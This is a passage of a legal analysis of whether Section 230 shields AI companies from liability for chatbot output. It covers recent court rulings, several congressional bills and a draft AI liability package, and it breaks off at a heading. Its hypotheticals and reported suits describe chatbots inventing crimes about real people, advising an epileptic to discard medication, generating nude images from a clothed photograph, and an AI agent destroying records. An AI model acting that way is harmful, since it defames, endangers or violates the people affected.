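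AI companies can reasonably argue from *Accusearch* that they don't encourage the harmful content. Accusearch wanted the confidential records and paid for them, while an AI company generally tries to stop its chatbot from inventing crimes. But the Denver court had to look for encouragement because other people had gathered the records. The definition covers "creation or development", and a company that creates content may be a provider whether or not it intended the harmful part. Neither decision resolves how far that applies to a company whose software wrote the words without any employee seeing them.

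In a 2023 article quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley place AI products on "something like a spectrum" from search engines, which Section 230 is more likely to cover, to creative engines, which it is less likely to cover. One chatbot can do both jobs in a single conversation, so whether Section 230 applies may depend on the particular sentence or image that a plaintiff complains about.

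### Five examples

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local dentist, and it replies that she went to prison for insurance fraud. That claim has never appeared in any court record, article or post. Neither the prompt nor the training data contained it. Section 230 probably doesn't protect the company behind the chatbot, because the model produced the accusation that makes the reply unlawful. The protection for good-faith removals in (c)(2) wouldn't help either, since the company hasn't restricted access to anything.

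A search summary that misstates its source is a closer case. Suppose an AI summary says that a jury convicted a restaurant owner of tax evasion, but links to an article reporting that the jury acquitted him. This resembles the deleted "not" in *Roommates.com*, and the restaurant owner should have the better argument. The company would cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which a man complained that a Google result for his name seemed to connect him with a case about indecency with a child. The snippet had run together text about two separate cases that appeared one after the other in the source. A federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that Section 230 protected Google because its automated edits, such as removing spaces and changing the font, hadn't materially contributed to the alleged libel.

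Google's snippet consisted of words from the source, however misleadingly arranged, while the summary makes a statement that the source contradicts. A German court relied on a similar distinction in 2026, after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams, apparently by mixing them up with other companies. Techdirt reported that the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google and treated the overview as the company's own content. Germany has no Section 230, so the decision is not a precedent for American courts, but it also depended on whose words they were.

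American courts might also draw on a ruling about LiveRamp, a company that compiled information about people into files for sale. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the court found the company at least partly responsible for creating the files and therefore a content provider. A chatbot's summary that combines facts from ten websites into a new profile of someone looks like one of those files.

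An accurate summary of a false article would give the company a much better defense. If the article contained the false claim that the jury convicted the restaurant owner, and the AI summary reworded the claim, the falsehood would have come from the article. Under the material contribution test, rewording a libel without making it worse shouldn't count as developing it. But a court that asked only who composed the sentence would reach the opposite result.

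The company's position is strongest when the chatbot quotes someone exactly. If a user asks what customers think of a plumber, and the chatbot reproduces an online review word for word with a link, the reviewer provided the information and the company passed it on, much as a search engine does. An introduction that the chatbot adds, such as "This plumber is known for cheating people," would be the company's own, like the staff note above the post on the gardening forum. The reviewer's words must also be real, because a quotation the model invented is no different from any other accusation it invents. An exact quotation could still expose the company to a copyright claim.

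Personas are more complicated because several people can contribute to the result. On some services, one user describes a character and other users chat with it. Suppose the description reads "a blunt doctor who tells patients to throw away their pills", and the character tells someone with epilepsy to do so. The description is third-party content, much like the comments in the blank box at Roommates.com, and the company could argue that its author supplied what made the advice dangerous. But the model wrote the advice and fitted it to that patient's questions. If the description had said only "a friendly doctor", its author would have contributed nothing harmful, and the company's argument would be much weaker. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has suggested that courts could end up treating the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear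 precedent.

When an AI system alters a photograph, the user supplies the picture and the instruction, and may be the only person who wants the unlawful result. For example, a man might upload a photograph of a clothed colleague and ask an image generator to show her naked. The company would compare itself to the maker of photo-editing software, which isn't responsible for every picture people make with it. But the photograph was lawful when the man uploaded it, and the company's system made the alteration that the colleague would sue over. Both can be responsible, the man for requesting the image and the company for making it.

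If he had made the picture with ordinary editing software and posted it on a social network, the network could invoke Section 230 against her state-law claims, as it could for any other post. A company that runs both the image generator and the network may lose that defense because it helped create what it published. Courts may have to consider this question in lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. *Breaking down a class action lawsuit filed over Grok undressing controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes one plaintiff's claim that Grok altered a clothed photograph of her and posted the result publicly. A federal judge in California has refused to pause that class action or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

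### What courts have ruled so far

The most important decision to date is *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, decided on March 24, 2026. The plaintiffs had lost money on shares in a Chinese company after clicking on fraudulent investment ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's advertising tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which can write new text and generate images for an ad. Meta asked Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court for Northern California, to dismiss the case under Section 230, arguing that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided all the offending content.

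Seeborg refused. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces his account of an experiment by a Reuters journalist. The journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about whether people were interested in making 10% a week. The tool produced versions that contained that question but also added other language, including a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool wouldn't have produced such language without the scammers' "inspiration", but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

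With that reasoning, Seeborg rejected the argument that output belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. He also applied *Roommates.com* directly, because the added promises were themselves part of the alleged fraud. He may have gone further than that case in another passage, where he relied on *Forrest v. Meta Platforms*, a 2024 decision from the same court about fake cryptocurrency advertisements. He read *Forrest* as accepting that a company could lose protection by optimizing an advertisement's appearance to attract more clicks. Tushnet (2026) explains in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that Seeborg distinguished between structuring the information that users provide, which Section 230 allows, and creating it. Making an advertisement look better seems nearer to structuring, unless the improvement adds to the deception.

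In *Bouck*, Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and he held that those allegations, if proved, would defeat Meta's Section 230 defense. He did not hold that Meta had created the advertisements or that Section 230 never covers AI output. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the ruling doesn't bind other courts and that the Ninth Circuit may never endorse it. The case also involved a tool for advertisers on a social network, not a chatbot that answers users' questions.

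Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that the decision could be read more broadly, to mean that Section 230 covers output that repeats a source or a user verbatim but not new output. This simple rule would settle the dentist's case and the exact quotation. But it would leave almost no protection for an accurate summary in new words, even though the material contribution test might allow it.

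On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, a suit over a similar scam. Those plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, but not that its AI had helped write them. He held that Section 230 barred the claim because the scammers alone had created the fraudulent content. Together, the two rulings draw the line for Section 230 protection between distributing false content and writing it.

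In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a federal law that bars certain state-law class actions about securities fraud. The plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 by alleging that Meta itself made false statements in the advertisements, and the same allegation brought their case under that law. Seeborg didn't withdraw his earlier reasoning about Section 230, but the dismissal ended a case that might have tested it on evidence.

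Other decisions bear on the question only indirectly. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a judge in the same California court held that a website doesn't lose Section 230's protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. That AI sorted other people's content, so the ruling offers little help to a company whose AI writes its own. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, because it considered the recommendations TikTok's own expression. If recommending other people's videos can count as a company's own speech, text written by its chatbot should count more easily. But other appeals courts, including the Second Circuit in a case about Facebook, have held that Section 230 protects recommendations.

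The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August survey of these rulings, still described Section 230's application to new generative AI features as an issue of first impression, one courts have yet to decide. This is partly because lawyers have been fighting chatbot cases on other grounds. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that many of the first suits over conversational AI rested on theories that don't depend on Section 230. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let a defamation suit over Google's chatbot proceed and said the early stages depended on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

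AI companies may also have a tactical reason to avoid a Section 230 defense. A company that claims First Amendment protection for its chatbot's answers as its own speech will find it awkward to argue in the same case that someone else provided them.

An appeals court could take years to answer this question. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on the nature of the Section 230 defense arose because Meta wanted to appeal before trial. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticizes the result. Under the ruling, a company generally can't appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defense. It has to continue with the case, and many companies would settle before a final judgment. A plaintiff whose entire case is dismissed, however, can appeal at once,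 so in California and the other states the Ninth Circuit covers, the first appellate decision on chatbot output may come from a case the AI company won in the trial court.

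## Earlier bills to exclude generative AI from Section 230

Congress could settle whether Section 230 protects chatbot output by amending the law rather than repealing it. In June 2023, three months after Cox and Wyden said publicly that the law didn't protect ChatGPT's output, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 1993, a bill to remove Section 230 protection for claims involving generative AI. It stalled when a single senator objected to passing it. Later bills dealt with narrower problems, such as sexual deepfakes and harmful recommendations, and none had become law when Blackburn released her draft in March 2026.

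### What S. 1993 would have changed

The U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), which its sponsors called the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, would have added an item to subsection (e), the list of exceptions to Section 230. Under the new item, an online service could not use Section 230 against a civil claim or criminal charge, under federal or state law, if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service.

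The exception would have helped state prosecutors but not federal ones, whom Section 230 has never limited. Its main effect would have been on private lawsuits. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, said the bill would let Americans harmed by generative AI sue the companies responsible. The bill would only have removed a defense, not created a new ground for suing, so the dentist whom a chatbot falsely accused of insurance fraud would still have had to prove libel.

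The bill defined generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. The word "capable" made coverage depend on what a system could do in general, so a chatbot would have counted even when it copied a customer's review word for word. The word "and" was a drafting weakness, because the maker of a text-only model could have argued that its product fell outside the definition. A court would probably have rejected that argument, since ChatGPT wrote only text in June 2023 and was an obvious target of the bill.

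S. 1993 kept one protection for services that use AI, the (c)(2)(A) clause on good-faith removals. A site whose AI system deleted a post could still have relied on that clause, but it would have lost (c)(1), so the user who wrote the post could have sued and tried to show bad faith.

The bill did not preserve the neighboring clause, (c)(2)(B), which protects companies that supply filtering tools to others. Parental-control software that used a generative model to screen web pages might have lost that protection, even though Hawley promoted the bill as a help to parents.

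People who merely repeated a chatbot's output would have kept their protection, because the exception applied only to claims against the provider of a service. If a chatbot invented a story about a dentist and a reader reposted it, the reader could have invoked Section 230, but the chatbot's maker could not.

Hawley's office described the bill's effect on existing law in two ways. When the bill was introduced, the office said it "strips immunity" from AI companies, which implies that they had immunity. Six months later, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023) said the bill "would clarify" that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI claims. An AI company could cite the first description as evidence that Section 230 protects it today, and a plaintiff could cite the second as evidence that it does not. Neither should carry much weight in court,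 since Congress can fail to pass a bill for many reasons, including a belief that the law already does what the bill proposes.

### The dispute over "use or provision"

Critics feared that the words "use or provision" would reach far beyond chatbots, including to sites that merely host what their users make with AI. If the member of the gardening forum asks ChatGPT to write the false post about the nursery and then pastes it into the forum, the nursery's claim involves generative AI in the ordinary sense of "involves." The forum's owner might worry about losing protection for a post that looks like any other.

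The bill's text resolves most of that worry. The exception applied only to the use or provision of AI "by the interactive computer service". Here the member used the AI and OpenAI provided it, so the forum should have kept its defense. The official summary, published as GovInfo's *A bill to waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act*, omits those five words, which makes the exception look broader than it was.

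The objection is much stronger for a service that has its own AI feature. Suppose the member uses the forum's AI tool to tidy up his draft before posting, and it corrects two spelling mistakes but leaves the accusation as he wrote it. Under *Roommates.com*, a website keeps its protection when it corrects a user's spelling. S. 1993 did not require the AI to have contributed anything unlawful, so the nursery could have argued that the claim "involves" AI because the forum provided generative AI and the member used it on this post.

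Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned in *Sen. Hawley fast tracks bill to strip generative AI of Section 230* that the bill would create liability for autocorrect, grammar editors and photo touch-up tools as well as for chatbots and image generators. Some of those tools might not have met the bill's definition of generative AI, since an older spelling checker picks from a fixed dictionary and can't generate novel media. But by 2023 companies were already building language models into writing software, and they would have had to litigate which tools the definition covered.

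*Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, raises concerns about users who deliberately instruct a model to create something harmful. S. 1993 would have applied to such cases in the same way as to a chatbot that invented a libel unprompted. The company could still have argued that the user caused the harm, but only under ordinary tort law, perhaps at trial.

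The sponsors' public defense was more general. Blumenthal said AI companies should "take responsibility for business decisions as they're developing products". Hawley told the Senate that the bill merely made huge companies liable "like any other company" and let parents go to court on the same terms as anybody else. These arguments fit a chatbot maker well but are less convincing for the forum with the spelling button, because libel law already had special rules before 1996 for businesses that repeat a customer's words, such as newspapers and bookshops.

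S. 1993 would also have removed the Section 230 defense in cases where existing law probably protects AI output, such as an accurate summary of a false article or an exact quotation. The bill would have covered these cases because a company that runs a chatbot is using generative AI regardless of what the chatbot writes. For accusations the chatbot invented, the bill may only have confirmed existing law.

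### The attempt to pass it in December 2023

The Senate sent S. 1993 to its Commerce Committee. On December 13, 2023, before the committee had considered the bill, Hawley asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. This procedure lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote, but only if no senator objects. Senators often use it for uncontroversial business, and sometimes to make a colleague oppose a popular idea in public.

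The law firm Akin reported in *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) that the technology policy group TechFreedom organized a letter to the Senate's leaders opposing the bill. Its signers included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that rarely shares a cause with the other two. The letter, which the R Street Institute (2023) also signed, was dated two days before Hawley's request. The signers called the bill "sweeping" and said it would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation.

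Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. As the Washington Examiner reported in *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023), he pointed out that no committee had considered the bill. He also argued that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation and that the United States needed to remain the leader in AI. But he agreed that Section 230 was "too broad" and said he would rather reform it than rescind it. Hawley replied that he only wanted to "open up the courtroom doors" for parents.

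Cruz was an unexpected opponent. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* credits him with popularizing the mistaken idea that Section 230 makes websites choose between being a "platform" and a "publisher". Techdirt welcomed his objection but considered most of his reasoning misleading. His complaint about procedure was fair at least for this bill, because a committee could have examined the spelling-button problem and narrowed the wording.

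The objection stopped the bill that day, but the bill remained pending until that Congress ended in January 2025. Hawley kept promoting it in 2024, when he said that people harmed by AI should have "their day in court", according to his office in *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans' Right to Protect Themselves*. He later took a different approach in the AI LEAD Act, which would create new claims against AI developers.

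### Bills on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms

Two bills from late 2025 would have left Section 230 in force but required companies to meet certain standards to keep its protection. One was about sexual deepfakes, realistic images that appear to show a real person naked or in a sexual act. The other was about the algorithms that choose what social media users see.

Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced an earlier version of the deepfake proposal in July 2024 as the Intimate Privacy Protection Act. According to Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* (2025), the bill would have let a service keep its Section 230(c)(1) protection only if it had reasonable processes for dealing with cyberstalking and intimate images, including removal within 24 hours. That bill expired too. On December 1, 2025, Auchincloss and Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican,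 introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025).

The newer bill would make two changes to Section 230. The first would again condition (c)(1) protection on a "reasonable process" for addressing cyberstalking and intimate privacy violations. A service would have to try to prevent them as far as practicable, take down reported material, keep data that victims might need in court, and remove content that a court has found unlawful. Federal regulators could add requirements. The takedown duty builds on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law that requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request.

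Maloy told KSL, in *Maloy's bipartisan bill aims to curb nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, that platforms would keep their immunities, but that these would be "predicated on their duty to act". Under the bill's text, (c)(1) "only applies" to a service that has the required process, and the loss of protection isn't limited to claims about intimate images. Under a literal reading, a forum with an inadequate process for deepfakes could also lose its defense against the nursery's libel claim. A court might read the provision more narrowly, because its heading mentions only cyberstalking and intimate privacy violations.

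The bill's second change, which matters more for chatbots, would expand the definition of an information content provider so that the "creation or development" of content includes "solicitation, encouragement, or the use of a generative model". The expanded definition would apply to all content, not just sexual images, so it would also be relevant to the dentist's libel claim.

This approach handles the gardening forum better than S. 1993 did. A forum that hosts a member's AI-written post has not used a generative model and would remain protected. A company whose own system writes an accusation would find it much harder to argue that someone else provided it. The spelling button would also cause less trouble, because the forum would lose protection only if it were partly "responsible" for creating or developing the content, and courts could still ask whether the forum contributed to what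 made the post unlawful.

However, the bill does not make clear who uses a model. When a man asks an image generator to undress a photograph of a colleague, he is using it in the everyday sense, and the company could argue that it only supplied the tool. S. 1993 avoided this problem by covering "use or provision", but that wording also gave it the breadth its critics disliked. Under the Deepfake Liability Act, the colleague would have to persuade a court either that the company also used the model or that running a system that produces the image makes the company partly responsible under the existing definition.

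The Deepfake Liability Act is also clearer about timing than S. 1993 or Title III of Blackburn's draft. Its changes would apply to information that a service makes available on or after the date of enactment. The last action in GovInfo's record of the *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025) is its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

The other bill, the Algorithm Accountability Act, was introduced in both chambers in November 2025. Senator Kelly's office's *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025) compares algorithms to manufactured products, whose makers are responsible for foreseeable harm from their design. Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah introduced the House version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025) would require social media platforms to take reasonable care in designing, training and running their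 recommendation algorithms to prevent foreseeable bodily injury or death. A platform that failed to would lose (c)(1) protection, and the injured person, or the family of someone who died, could sue in federal court for compensatory and punitive damages. The platform couldn't force the dispute into private arbitration.

The House text covers only for-profit platforms with at least a million registered users and excludes several kinds of service, including email, shopping and product-review sites. Platforms could still sort posts by date or answer a user's search without triggering the duty. The bill would have applied most directly to cases like *Anderson v. TikTok*, over the "Blackout Challenge" video. The plaintiff would not have had to argue that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech.

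Under this bill, a company could lose the (c)(1) defense only by breaking the duty of care, so a judge would have to decide whether the company had been careless before knowing whether the defense was available. That usually takes evidence from inside the company and sometimes a trial, so even a platform that eventually won might lose the early dismissal that makes Section 230 so valuable.

The bill would not generally cover what a chatbot writes. It covers systems that rank, recommend or "similarly curate" content based on personal data, and composing an answer is a different activity. A company that offers chatbot characters could still be affected if it counted as a social media platform. Recommending a character to a teenager based on the teenager's past activity looks like a covered recommendation. The dispute over who provided the character's replies would remain unresolved.

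According to Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* (2023), Senator Marco Rubio's DISCOURSE Act of 2023 would have treated dominant platforms as content providers under Section 230 if they used algorithms to target other people's content at users. The platforms would have lost protection for a large share of what they show, whether or not AI had written any of it.

### From exemption to repeal

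Other bills would have withdrawn protection because of a company's behavior, whatever technology it used. The CASE-IT Act of 2023 would have suspended a company's Section 230 defense for a year if it created illegal content, materially contributed to it or induced someone else to make it. The "Bad Samaritan" exception in Blackburn's December 2025 plan was similar, but required a platform to act purposefully. Exceptions of this kind do little for most people harmed by a chatbot, because a company that tries and fails to train its model not to make up crimes has not set out to facilitate a crime.

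Repealing Section 230 entirely avoids the need to define AI or bad behavior. Full repeal gained prominent support in May 2024, when Representatives Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a discussion draft to end Section 230 after December 31, 2025. They presented the deadline as a way to make technology companies negotiate a replacement with Congress, a strategy some sponsors of Graham's bill later adopted. Their draft did not single out AI. Congress never passed it, and Section 230 remained in force after the proposed end date.

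Durbin tried next, in March 2025, proposing an amendment to add a repeal of Section 230 to a fentanyl bill, which became law without it. Graham's two-year sunset followed in December, and Blackburn copied it into her AI draft three months later. These repeal proposals were largely independent of the AI bills from the same period. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed their exemption to decide how Section 230 should treat generative AI, while the repeal proposals expressed dissatisfaction with how it treated older technologies.

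S. 1993 and a repeal would have nearly the same effect on a suit over a chatbot's invented accusation, since the company could not use (c)(1) under either. They differ more when a chatbot service also lets users publish conversations, characters or comments, as many do. If one user posted a comment about another, the company would keep its protection under S. 1993 but lose it under a repeal. A repeal would also remove (c)(2)(A), which S. 1993 was drafted to keep. An AI company sued by an abusive user it had suspended would then need to rely on its contract with that user or on the First Amendment.

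The difference between an exemption and a repeal has also shrunk for the largest platforms since 2023, because Google, Meta and X have all built generative AI into their main services. If Congress passed the wording of S. 1993 today, plaintiffs suing those companies would have good reason to look for any involvement of AI in the events behind their claims. Small forums without such features would keep nearly all their Section 230 protection under an exemption but lose all of it under a repeal.

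However, S. 1993 had no delay clause, so its exemption would have applied from the day the bill became law, although the bill didn't specify whether it covered earlier harm. Under Blackburn's draft, a chatbot company could keep arguing for Section 230 protection for another two years. The table compares S. 1993 with the December "Bad Samaritan" plan and the repeal in the March draft.

| Approach | Who loses protection | For which content | When |
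|---|---|---|---|
| AI exemption (S. 1993, 2023) | Online services that use or provide generative AI; their users keep it | Anything behind a claim that involves the service's own AI, except good-faith removals under (c)(2)(A) | On enactment |
| Exception for bad actors (Blackburn's plan, December 2025) | Platforms that purposefully solicit or facilitate criminal content | User content that violates federal criminal law, in civil suits | No start date known, since Blackburn's office released only a summary |
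| Full repeal (Blackburn's draft, March 2026) | Every online service and user, with or without AI | All third-party content, and decisions to remove it | Two years after enactment |

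## The new grounds for suing AI developers

Repealing Section 230 would remove a defense, but anyone suing an AI company would still need a legal claim. Blackburn's draft would create new federal claims in several titles. Some cover narrower matters, such as employers' reports on jobs lost to AI (Title II) and the removal of labels showing where content came from (Title XIV). The table lists the four titles that matter most to people harmed by chatbots and other AI products. Of these, only Titles VII and XII would let the injured person sue.

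| Title | Whom it covers | Who could sue | What they could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (duty of care) | Chatbot developers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | Penalties under the FTC Act; damages or restitution for a state's residents |
| V (chatbots and minors) | Anyone offering a chatbot in the US | US Attorney General; state attorneys general, for court orders only | Civil penalties of up to $100,000 per violation, restitution |
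| VII (product liability) | Developers of any AI system, and some deployers | US and state attorneys general, injured individuals, classes of individuals | Damages and legal fees; civil penalties of unspecified size for the US Attorney General |
| XII (digital replicas) | People and platforms that distribute unauthorized replicas, and sellers of tools made for the purpose | The person depicted and others with rights to their likeness | Set sums from $5,000 up to $750,000 per work, or actual losses plus profits if higher |

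### The duty of care for chatbots

Title I would require chatbot developers to use reasonable care in designing, developing and operating their chatbots, to prevent and reduce harm to users. The duty would apply only if a reasonable person would agree that the developer could have foreseen the harm and that the chatbot's design, development and operation were "contributing factors". That is a looser link to the harm than Title VII's "proximate cause", which means a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible.

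The duty protects only users, so the dentist whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud would get no help from Title I unless she had been using the chatbot herself.

The FTC would write rules setting minimum safeguards, but Title I sets no deadline. Companies could therefore owe the duty before they knew what the FTC expected. Breaking the duty would count as violating an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, which can lead to civil penalties even for a first violation. State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents, though not while the FTC had a case pending against the same company over the same violation.

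The paragraph on state lawsuits appears to contain a drafting mistake. It lets states sue a "covered platform", a term that Title I never defines and that Title IV uses for social media and similar services. A company that offered only a chatbot could argue that the states had no power to sue it.

Senators have since discussed a duty of care that the commerce secretary would enforce instead. In September, they were debating whether to let the secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

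### Age checks and the ban on AI companions for minors

Title V, the GUARD Act, began as a bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would require anyone offering a chatbot in the United States, whatever their size, to give each user an account and verify the user's age. Companies could check government identification or use another reliable method, but asking for a birth date would not be enough. On the day the title took effect, they would have to freeze every existing account until its owner passed the check.

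Minors could still use ordinary chatbots but not AI companions. The draft defines a companion as a chatbot that gives human-like responses and is designed to "encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic conversation. An app offering a virtual girlfriend clearly qualifies. A general-purpose assistant that remembers a teenager's troubles and asks about them the next day is harder to classify.

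All chatbots would have to tell users that they are not human, at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. They could not claim to be licensed therapists, doctors or lawyers.

The Attorney General could seek up to $100,000 for each violation of these rules. The draft doesn't say whether each unchecked account is a separate violation. If it is, a company with a thousand unchecked accounts could owe $100 million. The title also creates two crimes, one involving chatbots that encourage suicide or violence and the other involving chatbots that risk drawing minors into sexual conduct. Both carry fines of up to $100,000 per offense and no prison term. Because the crime consists of designing, developing or offering the chatbot, a court might count one offense per chatbot, however many conversations it had.

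Families could not sue under Title I or Title V, but they might use violations of either title as evidence. Under Title VII, an AI system that violates an applicable product safety law or regulation counts as defective with respect to the risks the law or regulation was meant to reduce. A family could point to a missing age check or a breach of the FTC's safeguards, if the court accepted the underlying requirements as product safety rules. A company that followed every rule could still lose, because Title VII treats compliance only as something a court may consider.

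### AI as a product

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have hesitated to apply it to information. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable under it after two people relied on the book and ate poisonous mushrooms. Title VII, based on Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act, would settle part of the question of whether product liability law covers information by making every AI system a "covered product".

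The draft takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law on federal AI research. The AI LEAD Act, as introduced in Congress, had a longer definition that listed machine learning, statistical models and other computational methods, "whether dynamic or static". Either definition would probably cover both chatbots and software that screens job applicants. Title VII of the draft has no exception for small companies or free software, so a student who adapted a model and posted it online could count as a developer.

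The draft's definition of harm is also broad. Besides physical injury and property damage, it includes financial loss, damage to reputation, emotional distress and some losses to family members. It also includes "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Traditional product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses or damaged reputations. The same list appears in the earlier AI LEAD Act text posted by the Senate Judiciary Committee.

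Under Title VII, the dentist could sue even though she never used the chatbot. She would have to prove one of the title's grounds for liability, but the title doesn't mention the special rules of libel law, such as the requirement that the statement be false. The developer would surely argue that the First Amendment requires those rules anyway. In the CLAIM Act, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has also proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on the proposal in October.

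Title VII offers four grounds for suing a developer:

1. The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
2. It failed to take reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings.
3. It made a specific promise or statement about the system, called an express warranty, that turned out not to be true.
4. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

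On each ground, the claimant must show that the failure or defect was a proximate cause of the harm. The usual civil standard of proof applies, so the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not.

"Design" includes the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning and even "unexpected skills or behaviors". If a chatbot invents crimes, its developer would therefore struggle to argue that this wasn't part of the design just because nobody programmed it to do so.

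A claimant suing over careless design must normally identify a reasonable alternative that was available when the developer distributed the system and could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. The claimant must also show that leaving it out made the system not reasonably safe. In a car case, the alternative might be a better-protected fuel tank, and in a chatbot case, a filter that the company had tested but not switched on.

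The claimant can skip this step if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The draft doesn't define that phrase, but the American Law Institute used it in an influential 1998 summary of product liability law, with an exploding novelty cigar as an example. Such a product is so dangerous and has so little use that the claimant doesn't need to propose a safer version. A general-purpose chatbot wouldn't easily qualify because it has many legitimate uses, but a chatbot built to coach people in starving themselves might.

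These rules suit products that leave a factory. A chatbot usually runs on its company's computers and may change from week to week, so the parties could disagree about when the company distributed it. The company might argue for the date it released the model, when people knew less about the risks. A claimant would probably argue that the company distributed it again each time someone used it.

The fourth ground is strict liability. The developer would be liable for harm from a defect even if it had "exercised all possible care" and the claimant had never bought anything from it. It would also be responsible for defects that appeared when people misused the system in foreseeable ways.

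The draft is unclear about how a claimant would prove such a defect. It requires a reasonable alternative design for claims under the first ground but not the fourth. A claimant could try to avoid the requirement by relying only on strict liability. A developer would reply that this would make the requirement nearly useless. The wording better supports the claimant, though the developer has a fair point about what the drafters likely intended.

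### When a deployer is liable

A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others. This includes businesses that build an app on another company's model, as well as ordinary users. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it intentionally misused the system and that misuse caused the harm.

Suppose a tutoring company licenses a model and gives it the personality of a friendly teacher. If the model's developer allows customers to do this, the change isn't a "substantial modification", because that term covers only changes the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. If the company instead removed the model's safety training and sold the model as a therapist, the company would probably be liable as a developer.

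A man who broke an image generator's rules by using it to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph could also be liable as a deployer, because he intentionally misused the tool. The company that made the generator might share liability if a reasonable safeguard would have stopped him.

On request, a court would dismiss from the case a deployer that had done neither of these things, as long as the developer was in the case and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place. That could be the title's most serious risk for a small business using a foreign company's model. Title VII would require foreign developers to name a US agent to accept legal papers, but a claimant still might not be able to collect any money.

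If both companies were at fault, each would be "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of the harm it caused. Joint and several liability normally lets a claimant collect the whole amount from either defendant, so a court would have to decide whether a claimant could do that here or could collect only each company's portion.

### Contract terms and who may sue

Section 721 would void terms that waive a person's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability under Title VII or applicable state law. It would probably void terms that force users into private arbitration or stop them from joining class actions. Because section 731 allows lawsuits over violations of section 721, merely including such a term could be grounds to sue.

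Individuals, their legal representatives, classes of individuals, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue in federal court. The draft does not list businesses among those who could sue, although the headings of its liability sections mention harm to a "business or consumer" and its definition of a claimant includes corporations. A hospital might therefore have no claim of its own under Title VII if an AI agent destroyed its records. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have since introduced a bill for such incidents. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* by the journalist Edward Graham (2026).

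### A claim by a 16-year-old's family

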